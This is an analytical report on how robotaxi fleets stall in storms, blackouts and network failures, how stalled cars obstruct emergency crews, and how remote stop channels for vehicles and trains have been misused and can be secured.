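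With the next storm forecast, Waymo paused its service at 4 am on 23 November, before the rain could strand any cars. It had been talking with the mayor's office for days and planned to return gradually as the weather improved (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). This coordination was a large improvement on December 2025, when the mayor had to ask by text what the fleet was doing. In the model's terms, a pause reduces *N* to zero before *r* can rise. However, it left the city without the service in the week of Thanksgiving, and pausing in advance works only for predictable events.

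### Preparing for an earthquake

An operator has no time to pause its service before an earthquake, which can also knock out traffic lights, the mobile network and depots at the same time and block roads with rubble. Koopman argued after the blackout that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backups for a catastrophic failure. Both told Reuters, in an article carried by the Cyprus Mail, that operators should need additional permits for fleets above a certain size.

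Waymo's position that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking is hard to accept. Cummings told Axios that California loses power all the time, and in December a fire at one substation overloaded a system that had handled smaller outages.

Backup remote operations would protect against the loss of a control centre and could raise *S* in a surge. With twice the staff, the 800 cars in the model could each make 4.5 requests an hour before a queue formed. But if the earthquake cuts the mobile network, *S* is zero regardless of staffing. Every car that requests help then stays stopped until the network returns, and at *r* = 3 half the fleet would be stopped within 14 minutes.

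Koopman's demand is therefore the more important of the two, provided the proof covers cars with no connection at all. He has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. In a useful drill, Waymo would cut the connection to several dozen cars among dark traffic lights and blocked streets, then count how many reached the kerb without remote help. The drill should include cars with low batteries and a depot without power, since both have already occurred in San Francisco.

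## Blocked roads, delayed emergency crews and recovery

A halted robotaxi does the most harm when it blocks an emergency crew responding to a call. San Francisco has the fullest public record of such cases. In nearly all of them, the car's own software stopped it, so they are only indirect evidence of what a remotely ordered stop would do.

### What the fire department reported in 2023

By early August 2023, San Francisco's firefighters had filed about 50 written reports that year of driverless cars interfering with their work. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*, a presentation by city officials to state regulators, listed five types of interference but gave no count for any of them:

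- stopping in the way of a crew travelling to an emergency
- stopping where fire engines enter or leave their station
- touching or nearly hitting firefighters or their equipment
- driving into the middle of an operation
- driving unpredictably near one

The first two are the kind of harm a badly placed stop causes. The other three involve moving cars, and a prompt order to stop or leave the area might have prevented some of them.

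A motion from San Francisco (2023), filed nine days later, put the total at nearly 60 reports since April 2022. On two occasions a Waymo car stopped within 15 feet (4.6 metres) of a fire station's driveway and kept vehicles from leaving. When this happens, the department has to send a crew from farther away. According to one report, it took more than eight minutes to get a driverless car away from a station. In April 2023 a Waymo car failed to give way on a narrow street, and the fire truck had to reverse and find another route. In August another stopped between a fire engine and a burning vehicle, and firefighters had to interrupt their work to move it.

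The city was arguing against larger fleets at the time and had a reason to present the worst cases. But nobody required crews or companies to report these incidents, so the count is probably too low. The cases were rare compared with the department's workload, since its busiest engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year. However, the department pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute, so even a short delay can matter a great deal on some calls.

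### The ambulance and the two fires of 20 December 2025

During the San Francisco blackout, which overloaded Waymo's remote assistants, at least three of the company's cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. Deputy fire chief Pat Rabbitt said at a hearing covered by Frances Wang that, at one scene, a Waymo car entered an area the city had told the company to avoid, and a firefighter went to deal with it.

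The 40-minute figure should be read with some caution because SFCTA miscounted the stalled cars in the same summary and did not explain how much of the delay came from other traffic on a gridlocked evening. It also did not say what happened to the patient. An ambulance can often back out from behind one stopped car, so a delay that long suggests that other vehicles had boxed it in or that it met several obstacles.

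Waymo gave a much narrower account in its filing, where it declined to speculate about the experience of emergency crews and mentioned two cases in which crews had disengaged a car and moved it by hand. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police had helped clear cars at at least four intersections, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Officers sometimes called the company or a tow truck and sometimes moved the cars themselves.

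These accounts can all be true because they measure different things. If an ambulance waits behind a robotaxi that eventually drives off by itself, the city counts a delay and Waymo counts no manual removal. The city's measure is closer to the harm, but Waymo's is easier to check because the car records who disengaged it. Comparing ambulance position logs with those of nearby Waymo cars could settle most of the dispute, but neither side's account includes one.

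### Austin and other cases in 2026

At about 2 am on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, as an ambulance was heading to a mass shooting. The customer who had booked the car said it blocked emergency vehicles "for a couple of minutes". An officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers and then drove it away. Waymo confirmed that a video of the incident was genuine, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*.

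Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way, but CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the car in the video creeping forward and still blocking the ambulance. Robert Luckritz, the head of the county's ambulance service, said his crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient. The blocked ambulance was therefore probably not the first to arrive. In a city with fewer ambulances nearby, the blockage might have delayed care.

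Four months later, in a letter to developers dated 8 July, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, including cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, but its letter does not list the incidents or compare their frequency with the distance driven.

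Some evidence suggests that the problem has got worse. Carroll told NHTSA that she was seeing "backsliding" on earlier improvements, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which relays a Wired report. Jalopnik also places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so its details are unreliable. On 14 September, a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo car in a standoff with a fire engine trying to enter the hotel's driveway, according to *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site.

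### How obstruction grows with the number of cars

One stopped car on a two-lane road slows traffic, but drivers can pass it in the other lane. Two stopped cars side by side close the road. The more cars stop, the more likely it is that some of them will line up across every lane.

Physicists call this percolation, the study of when scattered pieces join into something unbroken from one side to the other. Here, stopped cars join to form a barrier. Unlike ordinary congestion, which builds up gradually as more cars arrive, a barrier closes the road at once, however light the traffic is.

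*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019; later published in Physical Review E) examines a hack that disables many cars at once. The researchers simulated a three-lane road on which drivers followed one another and changed lanes realistically, then froze a random selection of cars. The number of frozen cars ranged from a few to all of them, and traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of the runs.

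They then derived a formula for the probability that frozen cars block a road:

*P* = 1 − [1 − ((*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*))^(*ℓ* − 1)]^((*Lρ*)^*ℓ*)

Here *L* is the length of the road, *ℓ* the number of lanes and *ρ* the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if their centres are less than *s* apart, because a third car cannot weave between them. The researchers set *s* at 14 metres. The inner bracket is the chance that one set of cars, one from each lane, forms a barrier, and the outer exponent is the number of such sets. For a road one kilometre long, the formula gives these results.

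| Stopped cars per km in each lane | Chance that two lanes are blocked | Chance that three lanes are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Doubling the number of stopped cars on a two-lane road from three to six per lane nearly triples the chance of a blockage. This is one reason the harm from a false stop can grow faster than the size of the fleet.

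#### The model of Manhattan

Vivek and colleagues studied a whole city using a map of Manhattan's streets. They calculated each street's probability of being blocked, randomly marked it open or closed accordingly, and checked which junctions were still connected. The network broke into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. That is about 10 percent of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads bumper to bumper, or 30 percent of those on the road in intermediate traffic.

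Below about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, nearly every hospital and fire station could still be reached from anywhere in the city. Above about 20, almost every road was closed. The change is abrupt because the street network has its own percolation threshold, beyond which closed streets join up and cut off whole districts.

Present robotaxi fleets are too small to block roads across a large city. At the critical density, 1,000 cars would cover only 77 kilometres of lane, or about 19 kilometres of four-lane street. Waymo had roughly that many cars in San Francisco during the blackout. A single district is more vulnerable. In the Manhattan model, 2,500 disabled cars left more than 95 percent of street connections open across the island, but in one random run they closed over 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

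#### Why robotaxis differ from randomly placed cars

The formula assumes that stopped cars are equally likely to be anywhere, but robotaxis gather where passengers are. Suppose 12 cars stop on two parallel two-lane streets, each a kilometre long. If they are spread evenly, each street has a 22 percent chance of being blocked. If all 12 are on one street, that street has a 64 percent chance, and the average number of blocked streets rises from 0.45 to 0.64. With 48 cars, clustering lowers the average instead, because an even spread almost certainly blocks both streets, while clustering blocks only one. For today's fairly small fleets, the formula therefore probably underestimates the harm, especially on busy streets.

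The model also leaves out junctions, where many of San Francisco's cars stopped. Vivek and colleagues justify this by calculating that adding a 20-metre junction changes the chance of a blockage by only 0.02 percentage points on a one-kilometre road with 15 stopped cars per kilometre in each of two lanes. The change is so small because that road is almost certain to be blocked even without the junction. The effect is too large to ignore on a 100-metre city block with the same density of stopped cars, where their formula shows the chance of a blockage rising from 49 to 55 percent. A car in the middle of a junction can also obstruct two streets at once.

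Robotaxis can also block one another. On 4 July 2026, other robotaxis lined up behind a disabled Waymo car at Lake and Arguello streets instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers slowly realised that the line was not moving and overtook the cars one at a time. A queue in one lane leaves the next lane open, so it is less likely to form a barrier than the same number of scattered cars. However, it is much harder to pass where overtaking means using the oncoming lane. A driver needs about 7 metres of that lane to pass one car and about 70 metres to pass ten, plus room to pull out and back in.

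Two other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It treats every single-lane road as closed as soon as any cars are disabled, even if none of them is on that road. It also keeps the disabled cars in place, whereas nearly all the stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on.

Traffic can jam long before the road network splits into disconnected parts. Vivek and colleagues put the start of disruptive jams at about 5 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, and *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), a follow-up by Vivek, simulates jams that spread outwards from blocked vehicles. Such jams can delay an ambulance even when a route to its destination exists.

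### Finding the cars and reaching the company

To recover stopped cars, an operator must first find out which ones need help. It can normally see its cars on a map, but not if they stopped because they lost their connection, as Cruise found in May 2022. Reports then come from the public. Carroll has warned that a large number of emergency calls about stalled cars can delay the answer to a call about someone whose life is in danger.

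City staff then have to reach someone at the company. During the blackout, one of them waited 53 minutes on hold, while the mayor reached Waymo's executives "pretty immediately", Carroll said in testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor's contacts helped that night, but they can't replace a working emergency line. Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for sorting urgent problems from minor ones, according to SFCTA.

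Even a telephone line that is answered promptly works poorly when many cars stop. If each call takes three minutes, reporting 60 cars one by one takes three hours. According to the city's 2023 presentation, officers directing traffic by hand cannot safely leave a junction to talk to a remote adviser about a single car. A human driver would respond to a wave of the officer's arm. One call should therefore cover every car at a junction or in an area, and the company should work out which cars those are.

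KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* quotes Rabbitt as saying that remote operators sometimes cannot move a car even after a call, and that firefighters then have to move it.

### Manual override, towing and retrieval crews

With manual override, a police officer or firefighter gets into the car, disengages the driving system and drives away. This is quick for one car, and the Austin officer needed about a minute and a half. The method requires a trained person, a charged battery and ordinary controls, so it would not work the same way on a Zoox vehicle or a Tesla Cybercab.

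Most of the cars that could not drive on by themselves in the blackout waited for a crew. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had carried out 62 retrievals and that emergency personnel had moved two more cars, which fits the city's count of at least 63. Recovery time depends on the number of crews. If ten crews each needed 45 minutes to reach, check and remove a car, they would clear 63 cars in just under five hours, but would need about three days if a fault left 1,000 cars unable to move.

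The 45 minutes is an invented figure for a congested city. In 2023 Waymo reported an average of ten minutes for 58 retrievals, but the city objected in its motion that the company had not explained when it started timing. If timing started when staff decided to send a crew, the average leaves out the time each car had already spent in the road.

Operators can therefore shorten a large recovery most effectively by reducing the share of cars that need a visit. They can design cars to pull over without help and keep enough charge in them to do so. More crews would also help. At the March hearing, Waymo discussed using partners such as the delivery company DoorDash to give stalled cars ad hoc help. A courier might arrive sooner than a specialist crew, but without training could probably do only simple tasks.

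### Passengers in stopped cars

Waymo tells passengers whose car cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, though they may decide to leave. Support staff contact them when the car's software detects an interrupted trip, and passengers can also call through the car's screen or the app. The advice to stay seated is sensible in the middle lane of a fast road, but less useful after an hour on a quiet street, a few steps from the kerb.

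A car should base its advice to passengers on where it has stopped, because one message cannot suit every location. Support staff, like remote assistants, face a queue. If 300 trips end at once and each call takes five minutes, 20 staff need 75 minutes to speak to everyone. They should start with passengers on fast roads and those who cannot easily get out by themselves. Recovery crews could first clear any car that blocks a fire station or hospital, then follow the same order.

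### Restarting in stages

Waymo resumed service the day after the blackout, except in areas that still had no power. The exception was reasonable because the conditions that had caused the trouble persisted there.

A restart is riskier when the fault lay in the fleet itself. Engineers may believe they have fixed it, but the first full test comes when the cars return to the streets. Suppose the fault would reappear in one car in 50 during an hour of driving. If the operator releases 20 cars, the chance that at least one shows the fault within the hour is only 33 percent. With 100 cars, it is 87 percent. A small first group is enough to detect a fault that affects every car, such as an expired certificate, but rarer faults require a larger group or a longer wait.

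The first group of cars to restart should run where a second stop would do little harm, away from hospitals and major junctions and outside rush hour. The rest should stay stopped until the operator has seen how the first group performs.

### Who pays for the help

San Francisco and Waymo agree that the city's emergency personnel remove too many disabled cars. Carroll told the hearing that these personnel were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo said it had built manual override at the request of emergency services and did not want it to become the default. Its representative added that the company had helped train 1,000 San Francisco responders. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that even with better training, the city would still be doing the work.

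Mahmood's reply is fair. Training makes each removal faster but does not reduce the number of removals, and it takes up the time of city-paid staff. Local News Matters notes that there is no easy way to calculate the cost of helping Waymo. Invoices would also not show what may be the greatest harm, a fire crew answering a call late.

In 2023, a human driver in California who failed to yield to an emergency vehicle faced a $490 fine and a point on their licence. San Francisco could not issue that kind of ticket to a driverless car, because the procedure requires a driver to sign a notice to appear in court. A fixed charge for each car that city staff move would be simpler, since the company's logs record every manual disengagement. The charge would have to be high enough to make employing crews cheaper, and it should not depend on proving fault. But it would not cover cars that delay an ambulance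 and then drive away.

### How human drivers compare

Human drivers also block fire engines, park across driveways and cause crashes that close roads. Neither the city's 2023 evidence nor NHTSA's letter includes those cases, so neither can show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often per kilometre than human drivers do. Waymo says its cars in San Francisco have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. If that figure is right, the cars also prevent some road closures and ambulance calls on ordinary days.

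The data are better on how many obstructions happen at once. New York's records show at most about 30 simultaneous traffic accidents across the city, according to Vivek and colleagues. If each of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout had lasted two minutes, an average of about five cars would have been stopped at any moment over eleven hours. If the stops averaged ten minutes, the figure would be about 24 cars, all from one company and in a much smaller city. The comparison is rough, because a crash usually involves several vehicles and takes longer to clear, and accident records leave out breakdowns and double parking.

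Cities can plan their ambulances and tow trucks around accidents that happen mostly independently, because human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. A fault shared by a fleet of 1,000 cars could require more help in a minute than those services expect to provide in a day.

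## How an attacker can misuse the stop channel

An attacker can misuse a stop channel to stop machines that should be running, or to keep machines running when someone tries to stop them. Real attacks have so far hit other kinds of vehicle, and in each case below the vehicles stopped or would not start.

### Why stopping a fleet is the easier aim

An attacker who can forge a stop order can stop a car without controlling its steering, because the car's own software and brakes carry out the order. A forged order can go to a thousand cars as easily as a genuine one.

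An attacker doesn't need to know where the cars are. Vivek and colleagues placed disabled cars at random in their simulations, and that was enough to close roads. An attacker could also choose the time, such as the evening rush hour.

An attacker can sometimes stop machines without sending an order, because many machines stop by themselves when they lose contact with a server or do not get the help they asked for. Cutting machines off from their servers is often easier than forging an order, so a rule that machines should stop when in doubt also helps attackers.

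To keep cars running, an attacker has to block a genuine stop order, remove cars from the list of recipients, or alter the software that carries out the order. This does harm only if the cars need to stop at that time. If an operator sends two genuine fleet-wide stop orders a year, an attacker who blocks the channel for one day has about a 0.5 percent chance of blocking one. The danger is much greater if the attacker has also created the reason to stop, for example by tampering with the software that detects pedestrians.

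### Insiders and stolen logins

In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns were sounding out of control. They had bought the cars from a dealership that used Webtech Plus, a system that can sound a car's horn or block its ignition when the buyer falls behind on payments. In *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, Carlton (2010) reported that police had arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had fired. Police charged him with felony breach of computer security and said he had used a former colleague's password.

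Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* reports that the dealership had closed the accused man's own account when he left. It also mentions a database of 1,100 customers. If he could reach all of their cars, roughly one in ten was disabled. His role is an allegation, but owners did have to call tow trucks, and some lost pay because they missed work.

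The system prevented cars from starting, which is equivalent to the "do not start again" order for robotaxis, but it did not stop cars on the road. Someone with the same kind of login to a robotaxi console could do far more damage if that login let them stop cars in motion.

The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that people first blamed a systems failure, and that the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. The system treats an order from a valid account as normal, so the first sign of misuse is usually its effect on the vehicles.

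An attacker could also deceive someone who has a valid login. The two-minute limit in the California draft gives a company little time to check a suspicious geofencing message. If the company hesitates and the message is genuine, its cars could block a fire crew.

### Stop signals that any transmitter can send

A "radio-stop" signal applies the emergency brakes on Polish trains. In August 2023 people sent it without permission, and the trains braked because they had no way to verify the sender. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) reported on 26 August that the domestic security agency and police were investigating a disruption the night before. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend.

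The false signals continued after the weekend and halted 25 passenger trains in four regions on Tuesday, 29 August, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. The regions stretched from the Baltic coast to the south of the country, so one person with one transmitter probably did not cause all the stops.

The motives are unclear. Railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, which suggested a political purpose, but a cybersecurity website described the incidents as most likely a prank (Notes from Poland, 2023). Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. Some analysts objected to the word "cyberattack" because the senders had used the railway's own frequencies, but the distinction matters little to a fleet operator, since the trains stopped either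 way.

The rail operator said the passengers were in no danger. Railway signals keep the next train at a distance from a stopped one, but a stopped car on a ring road relies solely on the driver behind paying attention.

An open stop signal also has a legitimate purpose. A railway worker who sees an obstruction on the line needs to stop every train nearby within seconds, and having to enter a code could keep a train from stopping in time.

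Researchers have found a related weakness in American freight trains, though no attack is known. A device on the last wagon exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory first published by the US cybersecurity agency in July 2025, warns that an attacker could send the device brake commands. The device relies on a checksum, which shows whether a message was damaged on the way but not whether it came from the locomotive, so it accepts a forged message if the checksum is correct.

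According to CISA, an attacker could use the same flaw to send a forged command that stops the train suddenly or makes its brakes fail. The advisory covers every version of the protocol, but it describes no test on a moving train, so the physical effects are inferred. The attacker would have to be within radio range, because the flaw cannot be exploited over the internet.

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the industry had known of the problem for 20 years. Replacing the protocol means replacing equipment from several manufacturers. One of them, Siemens, says no software fix is planned because the weakness is in the protocol itself. Robotaxi operators can change their software much more easily, as long as they do not build an unauthenticated stop signal into the hardware.

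### Backends that check permissions badly

A backend has to check who is sending a command and which machines that person may control. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found that the Chinese company DJI had got the second check wrong for its Romo robot vacuum cleaners. He wanted to steer his own vacuum with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

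Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the man's credentials gave him access to live camera pictures, microphone audio, maps and status data from the vacuums. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* quotes him as saying that he could also control them remotely, and that he tested this with a friend. That he could control all 7,000 is a plausible inference from this small test and from the way the servers responded to him, but nobody showed that a single command would have moved or halted the whole group. He reported the flaw through journalists, and DJI says it has fixed it.

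A robotaxi backend shared by several companies could let one company stop another's cars. Suppose the backend serves 1,000 cars, and a local partner has a valid login for the 50 it operates. If the backend checks only that the login is genuine, the partner, or anyone who steals its password, can stop all 1,000. Stronger passwords would not fix this, because the backend does not check which cars the login is allowed to control.

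Attackers can also get in through software update services. During 2025 security tests for Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose customers include the bus maker Yutong. The provider has fixed them, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. A platform that serves several manufacturers could give an intruder access to more vehicles than any one manufacturer's servers would.

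Two of the testers, Indstøy and Tjomsland, make a broader claim about a private car in the slide presentation *Lion Cage*. After collecting data from Indstøy's own Nio ES8 for about two and a half years, they conclude that "anyone" could use it for traffic sabotage. In their public slides, they describe the car's data traffic and call update platforms "a weak link", but they don't report stopping the car. Their evidence supports concern about access more strongly than the claim that anyone could carry out such sabotage.

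### Attacks that only take the backend offline

An attacker can immobilise vehicles without sending them anything. In March 2026 an attack disabled the servers of Intoxalock, an Iowa breathalyser company. American courts require some convicted drink-drivers to use its breathalysers to start their cars. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reported that thousands of people could not drive.

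Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* makes clear that the figure of 150,000 in some accounts is the company's own count of its daily users, many of whom could apparently still drive. The stranded drivers blamed their devices' failure to connect to the company's services. The attack led to these stops, but they were automatic, so checking who may issue stop orders would not have prevented them.

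A similar attack two months earlier, on 26 January, took down the servers of Delta, a Russian maker of smart car alarms. Owners could not unlock their cars or silence the alarms, and some could not start their engines, according to Cimpanu (2026) in *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia*. The Record writes that the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported some users' engines had shut down while the cars were moving.

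Of all these cases, the Delta customers' accounts come closest to a hostile stop in live traffic. They are also the least certain part of the Delta story, because they come from customers through the local press and nobody has given a count. Delta said most of its services were working normally. Its website and telephone lines were down the next day, so it had to communicate with tens of thousands of customers through a social network. A robotaxi operator in that position could lose contact with passengers and police while its cars were blocking the road.

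A robotaxi fleet would be vulnerable to this kind of attack if its cars stopped soon after losing contact with the backend. The most likely explanation of the Wuhan outage is that the cars there did this without an attack. An attacker who wanted to repeat it would need to take down the servers that send the heartbeats, but would not need to understand how the cars work.

### Manufacturers and the states that can compel them

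A manufacturer that can update a vehicle's software over a mobile network has a way to disable the vehicle. A government with power over the manufacturer might order it to do so, and an intruder in the manufacturer's systems might do it directly. Ruter examined whether this kind of access to buses existed. No evidence has emerged that a manufacturer, government or intruder has used such access to stop buses.

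Ruter tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old VDL bus from the Netherlands in the summer of 2025. The tests took place in a disused mine, where no mobile signal could interfere. Yutong had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or leave it inoperable. The VDL could not receive updates over the air, and the testers judged that it could not be shut down remotely.

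Indstøy and Tjomsland are less cautious in their slides, where they say Yutong can remotely change, disable or destroy the bus's software. An attacker with that capability could stop the bus or make it ignore a stop order. Neither the slides nor Ruter's account reports that anyone stopped a bus remotely.

Press reports often missed that distinction. An Associated Press article carried by Fortune (2025) said the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off. A German outlet claimed the test had shown that 850 buses could be controlled and stopped from China, but electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) disputed this. The testers had examined only one Yutong bus. Ruter runs about 300 Yutong buses, and in June 2025 Norway had 660 Chinese electric buses, with another 1,200 on the way, according to the slides.

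Yutong has denied the claim, saying that nobody could manipulate the steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems, as electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reported. That does not answer Ruter's finding, because a bus without power stops whether or not anyone can control its brakes remotely. According to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*, the company has also called a remote shutdown technically impossible. That statement does contradict Ruter.

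Ruter's finding looks more convincing than the denial, because the testers identified the connection and the system it reached. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also considered a remote shutdown "technically possible" but found no evidence that anyone had carried one out. Yutong could settle the matter by trying to stop one of its own buses while independent engineers watch.

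The risk extends beyond Chinese vehicles. Jeppe Gaard, chief operating officer of the Danish transit agency Movia, said that any electric bus or car with online software access could in principle be deactivated remotely (Thubron, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*). A Danish review found no documented security gap specific to China (EconoTimes, *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, 2026).

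An audit that Movia commissioned in September 2026 gave Yutong top marks on several measures, including its management of software updates. This is useful evidence about protection against outsiders, but not about what Yutong itself could do under orders, because the company still controls even a well-protected update system. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, treats this kind of access as a national security risk, but its argument is based on what a government could do, not on any case in which one has done it.

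Disconnecting a vehicle from its maker is easier for a bus than for a robotaxi. The Yutong bus has only one external connection to its critical systems, so Ruter can isolate it fairly easily, and a human driver can continue the route. A robotaxi needs its backend and has no driver. Indstøy and Tjomsland expect that greater autonomy will integrate a bus's systems so closely that isolating them becomes impossible.

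### Interference with the radio link

Jamming blocks a radio link by drowning out its signals. It halts a car that follows a stop-on-silence rule and delays a recall under the other link-loss rules. To keep a car moving under a stop-on-silence rule, an attacker has to block the stop order and also supply heartbeats the car accepts, which is much harder than jamming.

In November 2025, a failure in Russia left hundreds of Porsches undriveable after they lost the satellite connection to their factory-fitted alarm modules, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Drivers in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities reported sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery. Some got their cars going by rebooting the module or disconnecting the battery for several hours.

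ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025) reports no confirmed evidence that the failure was a deliberate attack, though dealers would not rule one out. The case therefore shows the weakness of the rule but does not establish that anyone jammed the link. The rule makes sense against a thief, who might cut the link to avoid being tracked. But it also means that anyone who can block the link, or any fault that breaks it, can immobilise the car.

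A jammer on the ground would be ineffective against a whole fleet. One with a one-kilometre radius would cover about 3.1 square kilometres. At the average densities given earlier, that area would hold about four Waymo cars around San Francisco and nine in Los Angeles. It would hold more downtown, but still a small part of the fleet. An attacker who wanted to affect hundreds of cars would do better to attack something they all share, such as the backend.

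Weaker interference could still strand cars that need remote help, because it might spoil the assistant's video even if stop orders still got through.

### No documented attack on a robotaxi fleet

None of the mass robotaxi stoppages described so far, up to late 2026, is a documented attack. The Wuhan stoppage is the least certain case because the authorities do not seem to have published their findings, but no public evidence points to an attack.

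This record is too short to be very reassuring. Suppose large driverless fleets have operated for a total of ten fleet-years, which is a rough guess. If each fleet had a 10 percent chance of a successful attack every year, there would still be a 35 percent chance of seeing none in that time. If the yearly chance were 25 percent, the chance of seeing none would be about 6 percent.

Cases from other industries fill part of the gap. They show that people will misuse a stop function they can reach, even over a grudge against a former employer. They are less informative about the consequences because of where the stops left the vehicles.

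| Attack | Vehicles affected | Where the stop left them |
|---|---|---|
| Texas dealership, 2010 | More than 100 cars | Parked |
| Polish railways, August 2023 | Nearly 100 trains in one weekend, counting delays | On track protected by signals |
| Delta alarms, January 2026 | No reliable count | Mostly parked; some on the road, by users' accounts |
| Intoxalock, March 2026 | Thousands of cars | Parked |

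No confirmed attack has stopped a hundred cars in moving traffic, so the unintended stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan are better evidence of the harm such an attack would do than the cases from other industries. Those cases also can't be used to estimate how likely an attack on robotaxis is, because nobody has counted the remote stop systems that attackers tried and failed to enter, and robotaxi operators publish too little about their security for a useful comparison with a car dealership.

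An attack would probably look like an ordinary fault at first, as it did in Texas. Mistaking it for one would matter most when the operator restarted its cars, because an intruder who still had a valid login could try again to stop each group as it returned to traffic.

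## Protecting the stop channel without making it unusable

Every check that blocks a forged stop order can also delay or block a genuine one. The Polish radio-stop signal needs no code, so strangers can send it as quickly as railway workers can. A robotaxi operator has to decide how much of that speed to give up in order to block forged orders.

### Signed commands and replay protection

The control room signs an order with a secret key. Each car uses a matching public key to check that the order came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it. Someone who can transmit to the cars but lacks the secret key cannot forge an order.

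Checking a signed stop order takes little computation, because the order needs only one signature and each car checks it for itself. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes a much heavier load when cars report their software versions to a server. A car with 100 electronic control units, the small computers that run functions such as braking, can send the server 100 signatures to verify with each report. For 1,000 cars, that is 100,000 signatures.

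In an emergency, problems with the keys are the more likely cause of failure. If the certificate for the control room's key has expired, every car rejects the stop order. An operator could allow a grace period during which cars still accept stop orders under an expired certificate, but not software updates or orders to resume driving. The grace period should not cover keys that the operator has revoked, because a thief may have them.

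A signature does not prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order, perhaps during a drill, and sends it again at rush hour. Sequence numbers and time limits, which industrial safety messages already carry, let cars reject the copy. But sequence numbers can also cause cars to reject genuine orders. Suppose a backup control room starts from yesterday's data, in which the last order is number 4,100, but the cars have since received number 4,180. They will reject the backup's first 80 orders. The backup should therefore skip far ahead in the numbering before it sends anything.

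An attacker can also withhold a new order and let everything else through. Uptane, a security framework for vehicle software updates, deals with a similar problem by having one role sign a statement of whether anything new is available. A fleet operator could similarly put the number of the latest stop order in each signed heartbeat. If a car has seen order 4,180 and receives a heartbeat with the number 4,181, it has missed an order and can request it or park.

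### Separate keys for stopping and for updates

An operator should use separate keys for stop orders and software updates, so that a thief who steals the stop key can halt cars but cannot use it to install software that ignores stop orders or drives dangerously.

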